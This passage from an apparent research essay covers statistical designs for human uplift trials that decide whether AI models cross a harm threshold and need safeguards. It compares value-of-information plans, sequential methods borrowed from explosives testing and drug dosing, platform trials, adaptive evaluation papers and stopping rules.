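| Plan | Studies | Missed dangers | Unneeded safeguards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards without a study | 0 | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
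| Full trial only | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Intermediate study only | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Intermediate study, then a full trial after an alarm | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 2.2 |

The two-step plan is cheapest because the developer pays for a full trial only 43% of the time. It also misses more dangerous models than the other plans, because either study can miss one. If the intermediate study detected less than about 83% of dangerous models, the developer would do better to go straight to the full trial. A cheap first study is useful for screening only if it rarely misses a dangerous model, though it can raise many false alarms.

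For a stronger model, with p = 50%, neither study alone would be enough for the developer to drop the safeguards, but a model that passed both would have only a 3.6% chance of being dangerous. If the developer uses both studies, the intermediate one should come first, with the full trial run only if the model passes. In the example, this plan saves 0.35 units and costs 0.55, so it isn't worth it, though it would be if the safeguards were more expensive.

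The assumption of independent errors may not hold. If both studies use students who have never worked with AI, both could miss what a patient attacker would achieve, and passing the second would add little reassurance. An intermediate study should therefore differ from the trial in its participants or its method.

Pilots can also improve the trial that follows. In the Active Site trial, the floor effect cut the chance of detecting a tripling in the odds of success from about 90% to 73%. With a 5% false-alarm rate and p at 5%, this lowers a study's value from 4.0 to 3.2. For a doubling of the odds, which the trial had a 36% chance of detecting, the value is only 1.3. A pilot that cost 0.2 would have been well worth it if it had led the team to choose an easier task.

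### Choosing among many small measurements

Two recent papers automate decisions of this kind, but for evaluations with hundreds of cheap items. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) considers an organisation that already has people working with an AI system and wants to know whether to continue. The combination should beat both the person alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues want the same conditions in every uplift study. The organisation sees how the combination performs on each task, but to learn how the person or the AI would have done alone, it has to repeat the task, which takes expert time or computing.

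Their method, TEAM-DESIGN, gives each task a probability of a repeat by the person alone and another for the AI alone. Before rounding to fit the permitted range, each probability is

q = √[λs / (ηd²c)]

Here s is the likely error in predicting the outcome from cheap information, c is the cost of the repeat, and d is the estimated gap between the combination's advantage and the required advantage. The weight λ shifts effort towards whichever comparison is harder to settle, and η keeps total spending within the budget. The organisation estimates s and d from a pilot in which it runs all three conditions on every task.

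In simulations where one comparison was much harder than the other, TEAM-DESIGN led to the correct conclusion that the combination beat both alternatives 77.1% of the time. On the same budget, Neyman allocation, a classical rule that accounts for uncertainty and cost but not distance to the threshold, did so 65.1% of the time. When the two comparisons were equally hard, TEAM-DESIGN did worse than Neyman allocation, at 39.1% against 44.4%. A version given the true advantages scored 44.3%, so most of the shortfall came from noise in the pilot. Khosravi and Huo also tested the method on data from a real chest X-ray study, after shifting the averages to make the decision close. With a fifth of the budget needed to repeat everything, TEAM-DESIGN's typical error on the harder comparison was about a third smaller than Neyman allocation's.

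TEAM-DESIGN directs spending at a decision, as value-of-information analysis does, but it doesn't account for how bad each of the two kinds of error would be. It limits the chance of wrongly keeping the combination to 5%, then aims to make the harder comparison as easy as possible to settle. It would direct heavy spending to a close comparison even if a wrong answer would do very little harm.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, ask how often to pay for an accurate rating when a cheap, less accurate one is available. The evaluator collects the cheap rating for every item and the expensive one for a random sample, then uses the sample to correct the cheap ratings' average. The best sampling rate for a uniform sample is

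√[(cheap cost / expensive cost) × E / (V − E)]

where V is the variance of the expensive rating and E is the average squared error of the cheap one. If the cheap rating costs 1% as much and E is a quarter of V, the evaluator should buy the expensive rating for about 6% of items. The same precision then costs about a third as much as using expensive ratings throughout. If E is nearly as large as V, the evaluator should buy the expensive rating every time. When some items are much harder to rate than others, the evaluator can save more by sampling in proportion to the cheap rating's typical error on each item.

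Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on Chatbot Arena, a collection of head-to-head comparisons between models, by estimating how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1. The method needed about 40% of the baseline budget to reach a typical error of 0.05. The expensive rater was also an AI model, so the result doesn't show that the method would save as much with human experts. On a question-answering dataset with human ratings, the method still improved on the baseline, but choosing items by difficulty was little better than choosing them at random.

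Neither method can choose the four anchor studies, because both rely on many items to average out errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 200 expensive ratings just to estimate the sampling rate when they had no similar dataset to use. If evaluators treated models as items and gave each a 6% chance of a trial, they would need about 70 models to expect four trials. They would also have to multiply the correction from each trial by about 17, so one unlucky result could dominate the estimate. That estimate would be of the average harm across models, but regulators need to know the harm from a particular model.

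The methods are better suited to use within a trial. In a study like Amazon's, where experts graded plans that 527 people had written, an AI grader could score every plan while experts checked a random sample. That would cut the cost of grading, but not the cost of designing the trial or recruiting participants.

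## How should the next study depend on the last result?

Most of the designs above fix all four anchor studies in advance. In a *sequential design*, evaluators choose each study after seeing the results of the earlier ones. This can help because the most useful studies usually lie near the decision score, which nobody knows at the start. People who test explosives, drugs and slow computer simulations have been working on the same problem since the 1940s.

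### Testing explosives

Dixon and Mood published the up-and-down method in 1948. A tester drops a weight on a sample of explosive from a chosen height. If the sample goes off, the next drop is one step lower, and if it doesn't, the next drop is one step higher. The drop heights soon hover around the height at which half of the samples explode. As *Revisiting the Langlie procedure* (2024) notes, biologists can often run many trials at once, but explosives testers usually get one yes-or-no result at a time, so they may as well use each result to choose the next test.

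Evaluators could treat each anchor study as one drop of the weight and count a harm outcome above the harm threshold as an explosion. A study at the decision score is equally likely to land above or below the threshold, so the studies settle around that score. If evaluators start at a score of 50 and move in steps of 10, the invented example gives an 82% chance that the first three studies are at 50, 60 and 70, in which case the fourth is at 60 or 80. A study at 60 has a 16% chance of a false alarm, which would only send the next study back to 50.

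The up-and-down method needs little more than a rising link curve and a sensible step size, but its estimates are rough. According to *Up-and-Down and the Percentile-Finding Problem* (2008), Dixon and Mood recommended about 40 tests, and some military industries still use that many. In *The up-and-down method for small samples*, Dixon (1965) developed estimates for six tests or fewer and found that their typical error barely depended on the starting level or step size. This helps evaluators who can run only four studies and are unsure where to start.

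The ordinary method finds the model score at which 50% of participants succeed. *Stop using limiting stimuli as a measure of sensitivities of energetic materials* (2026) describes a biased-coin version that can find the score for other success rates. Suppose participants attempt a short task one after another, and the harm threshold is a 30% success rate. After a success, the next participant gets the next weaker model. After a failure, the next participant gets the next stronger model with probability 0.3/0.7, or about 43%, and otherwise the same model. At the score where 30% succeed, the chance of moving down is 30% and the chance of moving up is 70% × 43%, which is also 30%, so the tests settle around that score.

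Neyer's 1994 method also estimates the spread, which is how gradually the chance of an explosion rises as the shock gets stronger. The tester begins with guesses for the lowest and highest plausible median and for the spread. The first tests halve the range until at least one sample has exploded and at least one has not. The tester then looks for an overlap, meaning a sample that survived a stronger shock than one that made another sample explode. Without an overlap, the results fit a sudden jump from never exploding to always exploding, so the tester can't estimate the spread. Once there is an overlap, the tester fits a normal curve to all the results and places each new test where it adds most to the D-criterion, the measure of joint precision used earlier for the line's height and slope.

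These later tests fall on both sides of the median, near the levels where 13% and 87% of samples explode. In the invented example, those are scores of about 59 and 81. Evaluators with four studies would probably never reach that stage, but they could simulate it beforehand with *Gonogo* (2020), a software package for such experiments. According to Neyer Software's website, the usual confidence limits are valid for several hundred tests, but testers often use them with far fewer.

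### Using the size of the result

An explosion gives a yes or a no, but an anchor study gives a number. If evaluators reduce a result at the decision score to "above" or "below", they throw away about 36% of its information about where the threshold lies. Robbins and Monro proposed a procedure in 1951, called stochastic approximation, that uses the number:

next score = current score − (c/n) × (harm result − harm threshold)

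Here n is the number of studies so far and c sets the size of the correction. Dividing by n shrinks the steps, so late results don't move the estimate far. The best value of c is one divided by the slope, so c is 2 in the invented example. There, a first study at 50 gives a result about 10 points below the threshold on average, so the second study is at about 70.

If the link curve is straight and c is right, the estimate after four studies has a standard error of 5 score points, wherever the evaluators started. Two studies at 50 and two at 90 give the same precision, so on a straight line the sequence is no more precise than a well-placed fixed design. But with the sequence, evaluators don't need to know beforehand where to centre the studies. A bend in the curve also distorts the estimate less, because the later studies are close to the crossing.

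The procedure doesn't require a particular curve, but evaluators do need a rough estimate of the slope. If they start at 50 and assume a slope of 1 instead of 0.5, their corrections are too small, and after four studies the estimate is still about 5.5 points too low on average. If they assume 0.25, the second study overshoots to about 90, but the estimate recovers, with a standard error of 6.2 after four studies. Assuming too shallow a slope is therefore safer than assuming too steep a one, provided that a model scoring 90 exists.

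### Finding a drug dose

Early cancer-drug trials look for the dose at which an acceptable share of patients, say 20%, have serious side effects. O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher introduced the continual reassessment method for this in 1990. In a common version, doctors guess the rate of serious side effects at each dose, then raise all the guesses to the same power, which they estimate from the patients treated so far. The next patient gets the dose whose estimated rate is closest to 20%.

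Suppose the guessed rates for three doses are 5%, 10% and 20%. If early patients do worse than expected and the estimate of a falls from 1 to 0.8, the rates become about 9%, 16% and 28%, and the next patient gets the middle dose instead of the highest. Each result changes the estimate at every dose, and each decision uses all the results so far, whereas the up-and-down method uses only the latest one. But doctors have to trust that one number can correct their guesses.

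Evaluators could do the same with a link curve whose slope they know. Suppose their best guess for the decision score is 70, with a standard deviation of 10, and a study of a model with that score finds harm 4 points above the threshold. By itself, the study implies a decision score of 62, with a standard error of 10. Since the guess and the study are equally uncertain, they get equal weight. The new best guess is 66, with a standard deviation of 7.1, and the next study should be of a model scoring 66. After four studies, the standard deviation would be 4.5.

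### Searching for a crossing

Computer scientists face a similar task when a simulation is slow and they want to know which inputs push its output over a limit. Bryan, Schneider and colleagues, in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries* (2005), modelled the unknown output with a Gaussian process, a flexible curve that assumes nearby inputs give similar outputs and becomes more uncertain far from the data. They then gave every candidate input a "straddle" score:

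straddle = 1.96 × (standard error of the prediction) − |prediction − threshold|

The next test goes to the input with the highest score, which will be poorly known and close to the threshold. Under the fitted model, an input with a negative score has less than a 5% chance of lying on the boundary.

The rule doesn't depend on the Gaussian process, so evaluators could use it with a straight-line model. Suppose they have one result at 50 and one at 90, both exactly on the true line. The straddle score is 6.9 at 70, 2.7 at 60 and 80, and slightly below zero at 50 and 90, so the third study should be at 70.

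Bryan and colleagues tested the rule on a wavy function of two inputs, counting the experiments needed to classify 99% of points correctly. The straddle rule needed 106 on average, compared with 207 for always testing where the prediction was least certain and 617 for choosing at random. Testing where the two classes were closest to equally likely never reached 99%, because it kept returning to the first stretch of boundary it found. On a function with abrupt jumps, however, the straddle rule needed 963 experiments, while a rule that multiplied the chance of misclassification by the standard error needed 740.

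Ranjan, Bingham and Michailidis (2008) use a related rule. They calculate how far inside a band around the threshold each candidate's output is likely to fall, with a wider band where the prediction is less certain. *Design of Computer Experiments for Optimization, Estimation of Function Contours* (2016) uses a simulator of volcanic flows to illustrate the search for a contour.

These methods can also handle conditions other than the score. *Adaptive Design for Contour Estimation from Computer Experiments* (Shahrokhian, Deng and colleagues, 2025) extends the search to categorical inputs, which for evaluators could be novices or trained biologists, or different tasks. Unlike many simulations, anchor studies don't give the same answer every time. *Evaluating Gaussian Process Metamodels and Sequential Designs for Noisy Level Set Estimation* (2018) addresses this kind of noise and compares variants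 meant to hold up when evaluators have misjudged it. Even so, a programme of four studies is far smaller than a search that takes a hundred experiments. The straddle score is the most useful part for anchor studies because it is easy to calculate for any fitted curve.

### Ten models in order

Halving is the simplest sequential plan, and it assumes only that harm never falls as the score rises. Suppose evaluators have ten models, numbered from lowest score to highest. The crossing from safe to harmful could be below model 1, above model 10 or in any of the nine gaps between them, which makes 11 possibilities. Each study tests a model near the middle of the remaining range, so a verdict of "safe" or "harmful" rules out about half of the possibilities. Three studies can distinguish only eight possibilities and four can distinguish 16, so evaluators sometimes need four studies but never more.

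The researchers start with model 5. If it is safe, they study model 8, and if model 8 is harmful, they study model 6. If model 6 is safe, a study of model 7 shows whether model 7 or model 8 is the first harmful one. This sequence takes four studies, while studying every model in order could take ten.

This plan requires correct verdicts. If each verdict is right 80% of the time, all four are right only 0.8⁴ of the time, or 41%. An early mistake does the most damage. Suppose only models 1 and 2 are safe, but the study of model 5 wrongly clears it. If the next two verdicts are right, evaluators find models 8 and 6 harmful and conclude that the crossing is just above model 5. They have then cleared three dangerous models, 3, 4 and 5, and the plan includes no step to recheck them.

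Errors are more likely for models near the threshold, though. Suppose the ten models score 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95, and the decision score is 70. The study of the model at 45 is right 99% of the time, because the harm outcome there is 2.5 standard errors below the threshold. The studies of the models at 65 and 75 are each right only 69% of the time. All four verdicts are right 44% of the time, but evaluators place the crossing within one model of the truth 93% of the time, which may be good enough if they leave a safety margin.

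Repeating studies helps, but it uses many more of them. If evaluators run three studies at each step and take the majority verdict, each step is right 90% of the time and all four are right 64% of the time, but the plan needs 12 studies. *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning* explains why theory is less reassuring here than it seems. Choosing tests adaptively provably helps if the error rate stays below some limit, but a verdict becomes nearly a coin flip close to the crossing, and halving always ends up there.

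Explosives testers have a simpler remedy, the Langlie procedure. The tester works backwards through the results until there are equal numbers of explosions and failures to explode, then tests halfway between the latest level and the level of the earliest result counted. If the numbers are never equal, the tester goes halfway to the end of the range. Suppose a first study at 50 gives a false alarm, and studies at 25 and 37.5 then come out safe. Plain halving would continue at about 44 and could never get past 50. Under the Langlie rule, the two safe results outnumber the one harmful result, so the next study is halfway between 37.5 and the top of the range, 100, at about 69.

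### Four trials in a row or all at once?

Learning from each result takes time. Suppose each trial lasts eight weeks, as the Active Site trial did, and evaluators need four more weeks to analyse it and prepare the next. The table shows how precisely different plans could locate a sudden jump somewhere between scores of 0 and 100 if every verdict were right.

| Plan | Weeks until the last trial ends | Width of the range still containing the jump |
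|---|---|---|
| Four trials at once | 8 | 20 points |
| One trial, then three at once | 20 | 12.5 points |
| Two at once, then two more at once | 20 | 11 points |
| Four trials in a row | 44 | 6.25 points |

If harm rises in a straight line instead, choosing each study based on the last result helps much less. When evaluators' guess for the decision score has a standard deviation of 10, two studies at 50 and two at 90 predict harm at the true decision score with a typical error of 2.8 points. Knowing the decision score exactly would reduce the error only to 2.5, and no sequence of four studies can get below that on a straight line. Waiting 44 weeks instead of eight would therefore cut the error by at most about a tenth.

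The case for waiting therefore depends on how much evaluators fear a jump. Two rounds of two trials give most of the benefit in less than half the time. Evaluators can also use the second round to change a task that had a floor effect, which may help more than choosing a better score.

Staff and calendar time also limit the choice. Four trials at once would need four skilled teams, and Righetti thinks such people are scarcer than money. A single team could run one trial with four model arms, but that trial's quirks would shift all four results together. It could also run the trials one after another and reuse its protocol, but the models would become outdated in the meantime. At the pace of releases during the Active Site trial, about 20 new frontier models would appear over 44 weeks.

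### Why AI differs from dose-finding

Evaluators can only study models that exist, whereas a pharmacist can prepare almost any dose. If the best next study is at a score of 66 and the nearest available models score 58 and 81, evaluators have to use one of those. This does little harm if the link curve is straight and its slope is known. If the curve isn't straight, using a distant model brings back the bias that the sequence was meant to avoid. The order of the levels is also less certain, because a larger dose always contains more of the drug, but a model that scores 80 may be a worse teacher than one that scores 70.

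The range of doses in a drug trial is fixed, but the AI frontier moves while evaluators run their studies. If the frontier gains 10 points of proxy score a year, it rises by about 8 points during four successive trials, and a developer may withdraw the models used in the first trial before the last one starts. If evaluators find that models crossed the threshold between models 7 and 8, that may matter less by then because everyone is using model 12. People also get better at using AI, so the first trial's result may no longer hold when evaluators combine it with the fourth's.

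In early drug trials, doctors usually don't give anyone a higher dose until they have seen how patients coped with a lower one. AI developers, by contrast, move to the next model whether or not the last trial has reported. Hong and colleagues ran their trial in the summer of 2025 and published it in 2026, after companies had decided whether to release the models it tested. An anchor study can lead to tighter safeguards on a released model or inform decisions about later ones, but its result seldom determines whether developers go ahead with the next model.

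Adjusting after every participant could still work within a trial if the task is short. In a computer-security exercise lasting a few hours, evaluators could see each participant's result before assigning a model to the next. In an eight-week laboratory course where everyone starts together, results come too late to reassign anybody.

### Six-monthly, continuous and platform trials

Righetti proposes running a trial about every six months and using benchmarks to cover the releases in between, which amounts to a slow sequential design. With one model per trial, the fourth study would begin 18 months after the first, when the frontier would be about 15 points higher in the invented example. Righetti expects the trials to become more frequent over time, and suggests that companies pool the money or that government AI institutes run them.

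He doesn't specify how one trial should shape the next. A simple rule would be to test two models in each trial, one repeated from the previous trial and the available model with the highest straddle score on the latest fitted curve. Results for the repeated model would show how much had changed because of the date or the participants. If no model awaiting a developer's decision has a positive straddle score, the second model could instead be the strongest one evaluators still expect to be safe, which would extend the range they can clear.

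Recruitment would limit the speed of Righetti's continuous trial, which new participants would keep joining. Suppose 25 people join each month, and half of them get the newest model. An arm of 75, the size that Hong and colleagues planned for, would take six months to fill, and the last participants would finish two months later. By then, the newest model would probably have a successor. So a continuous trial needs either rapid recruitment or short tasks, and it can't produce a result by the time a model is released. But evaluators wouldn't have to wait for the next scheduled start.

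Medical researchers have a well-developed version of this idea, the platform trial, in which treatments join and leave under one standing protocol and share a control group. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested many COVID-19 treatments this way. For AI, a model would join when its developer made it available and leave when its estimate was precise enough or the developer withdrew it. Set-up is most of the cost of a trial, so keeping one running should be much cheaper than starting again for each model.

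A model that joins a study late is harder to evaluate because some of the control participants were tested before it joined. Suppose the success rate without AI has risen from 10% to 15% over a year, because ordinary software now includes more AI help. A new model joins, and 30% of the 100 people who use it succeed. Evaluators have 50 control participants from the same period and 100 from a year earlier. Comparing the new model's users with only the recent control participants gives an uplift of 15 percentage points on average, with a standard error of 6.8. Adding the older participants cuts the standard error to 5.3 but overstates the uplift by 3.3 points, because most of the control group then comes from the period when the success rate was lower.

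The total error is then 6.2 points, so including the old controls reduces the error slightly in this case. If the control group's success rate had risen by more than about 6.5 points, including them would have increased it. The bias also affects every model that joins late and grows as old participants accumulate, while random error tends to cancel out between models. An evaluator should therefore report the comparison with recent controls first. Similarly, people who used a reference model last year are a poor substitute for people using it now.

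### Adaptive methods for AI evaluation

Researchers have recently applied sequential design to AI evaluation, mostly where each measurement is cheap enough to repeat hundreds of times. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many questions in a benchmark the model gets right more than, say, 90% of the time. After each answer, the method updates the estimated pass rate for that question, then picks the question expected to reduce uncertainty in the count the most.

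On two benchmarks of multi-step tasks, the adaptive method needed 43% to 44% fewer answers than asking every question equally often. On MT-Bench, which compares two models' replies, it needed less than half as many. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, it gave no significant gain when the goal was to count the requests that a model refuses more than 95% of the time. The model refused nearly all of them, and it takes many repeats to establish that a refusal rate is above 95%, so both methods concentrated their repeats on the same requests. With a cut-off of 80% or lower, the adaptive method needed 54% to 84% fewer answers.

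A single run can also mislead. On GAIA, a test of web research, one run suggested that the model could answer 17 of 27 questions, but it probably answered only six reliably. Evaluators should check the proxy score with repeated runs before running an anchor study at that score, because an error would put the study in the wrong place on the link curve.

In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) give more of human judges' time to the translation models that seem best so far. They replayed 37 past translation contests with about 15 models each. With equal effort for every model, agreement with the full ranking averaged 0.924 on a scale where 1 is perfect and the top places count most. Choosing models with probability inversely proportional to their current rank raised the average to 0.951.

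The method produced lower agreement than equal effort, 0.849 against 0.873, when judges saw the easiest texts first and the researchers averaged the scores without adjusting for difficulty. The better models had faced harder texts, which lowered their averages. Estimating each text's difficulty and adjusting for it raised agreement to 0.903. Evaluators who give stronger models harder tasks would create the same problem. Zouhar and colleagues also warn that judges may become stricter as they see more good work. One of their methods lets new models join late and gives them more attention at first, which would suit a platform trial.

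A general rule for dividing effort has been proved under simplified assumptions. Each model is weighted by how much its place in the ranking matters, then sampled in proportion to the square root of that weight. Regulators mostly don't need to know which model is best, so the weights would have to favour models near the harm threshold instead of those at the top.

*RHOPE* (Shi and Li, 2026) is the closest of the recent methods to an anchor study, because it combines a few real outcomes with many easily generated predictions. It is designed for an experimenter who wants to pick the best of several treatments and can change how participants are assigned only a few times, between batches. Before each batch, a language model predicts how every participant would respond to every treatment. The method corrects these predictions with the real outcomes, then divides the next batch among the treatments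 to make the final choice as good as possible.

Shi and Li tested adaptive allocation with and without model predictions on seven cancer drugs, using real responses from 627 cell lines and simulated variation between patients. They measured regret, which is how much worse the chosen drug is on average than the best one, and set the regret from equal allocation at 100%. Adaptive allocation without predictions reduced regret to 42.6%. Adding predictions from the best language model reduced it further to 38.7%, a much smaller improvement than the one from adaptation alone. With predictions from a weak statistical model, regret was 54.4%, higher than with no predictions.

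Those figures assume that the experimenter already knows how closely predictions track outcomes. When Shi and Li estimated this from the first batch of a simulated experiment, with only about 10 real outcomes per treatment, other methods often did better. They also derived a condition for normally distributed data. Predictions lower the error guarantee only if

(n − 2) × ρ² > 1

where n is the number of pairs of predicted and real outcomes, and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.3, about the level of their best language model, an experimenter needs at least 14 pairs. If the same condition held for anchor studies, with proxy scores as the predictions, four studies would be enough only if the correlation between proxy score and harm outcome were above 0.71. Nobody has measured that correlation for a dangerous capability.

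### When to stop

Evaluators who check their results after each study and stop at the first reassuring one are more likely to be falsely reassured. Suppose they plan four studies of a model that sits exactly on the harm threshold, and clear it if the average result is more than 1.96 standard errors below the threshold. If they test once, after all four studies, they have a 2.5% chance of wrongly clearing the model. If they test after every study and stop the first time the model passes, the chance is about 6%. Requiring 2.36 standard errors at every test brings it back to 2.5%. A single study would then have to come out 11.8 points below the threshold to clear the model, and the average of four would have to be 5.9 points below, compared with 4.9 if they tested only once.

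A Bayesian method such as Kher and colleagues' gives a valid estimate no matter how the evaluators chose their tests. With only four studies, though, the estimate depends heavily on the evaluators' starting assumptions, so they should write those down before they see the first result.

Evaluators can use the straddle score to decide when to stop. After two studies at 50 and two at 90 that fall on the true line, it is positive only for models scoring between about 59 and 81. If the models awaiting a decision score 50 and 85, evaluators can stop, because the fitted line places the weaker model below the harm threshold and the stronger one above it. If a model scoring 65 is waiting, they are unlikely to settle its status with a reasonable number of studies. Its harm outcome is only 2.5 points below the threshold, and they would need about 16 studies of it to be confident that it is below. They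 should stop here too, and the developer should keep the safeguards on.

Before the first study, evaluators should agree to stop when no model awaiting a decision has a positive straddle score, calculated with the stricter margin for repeated looks. They should also stop when the value of information from the next study is less than its cost, or when its result would come too late to affect any decision. They should start again when a developer plans to release, without extra safeguards, a model that scores higher than any the evaluators have cleared, or when the repeated model's result changes by more than chance would explain.
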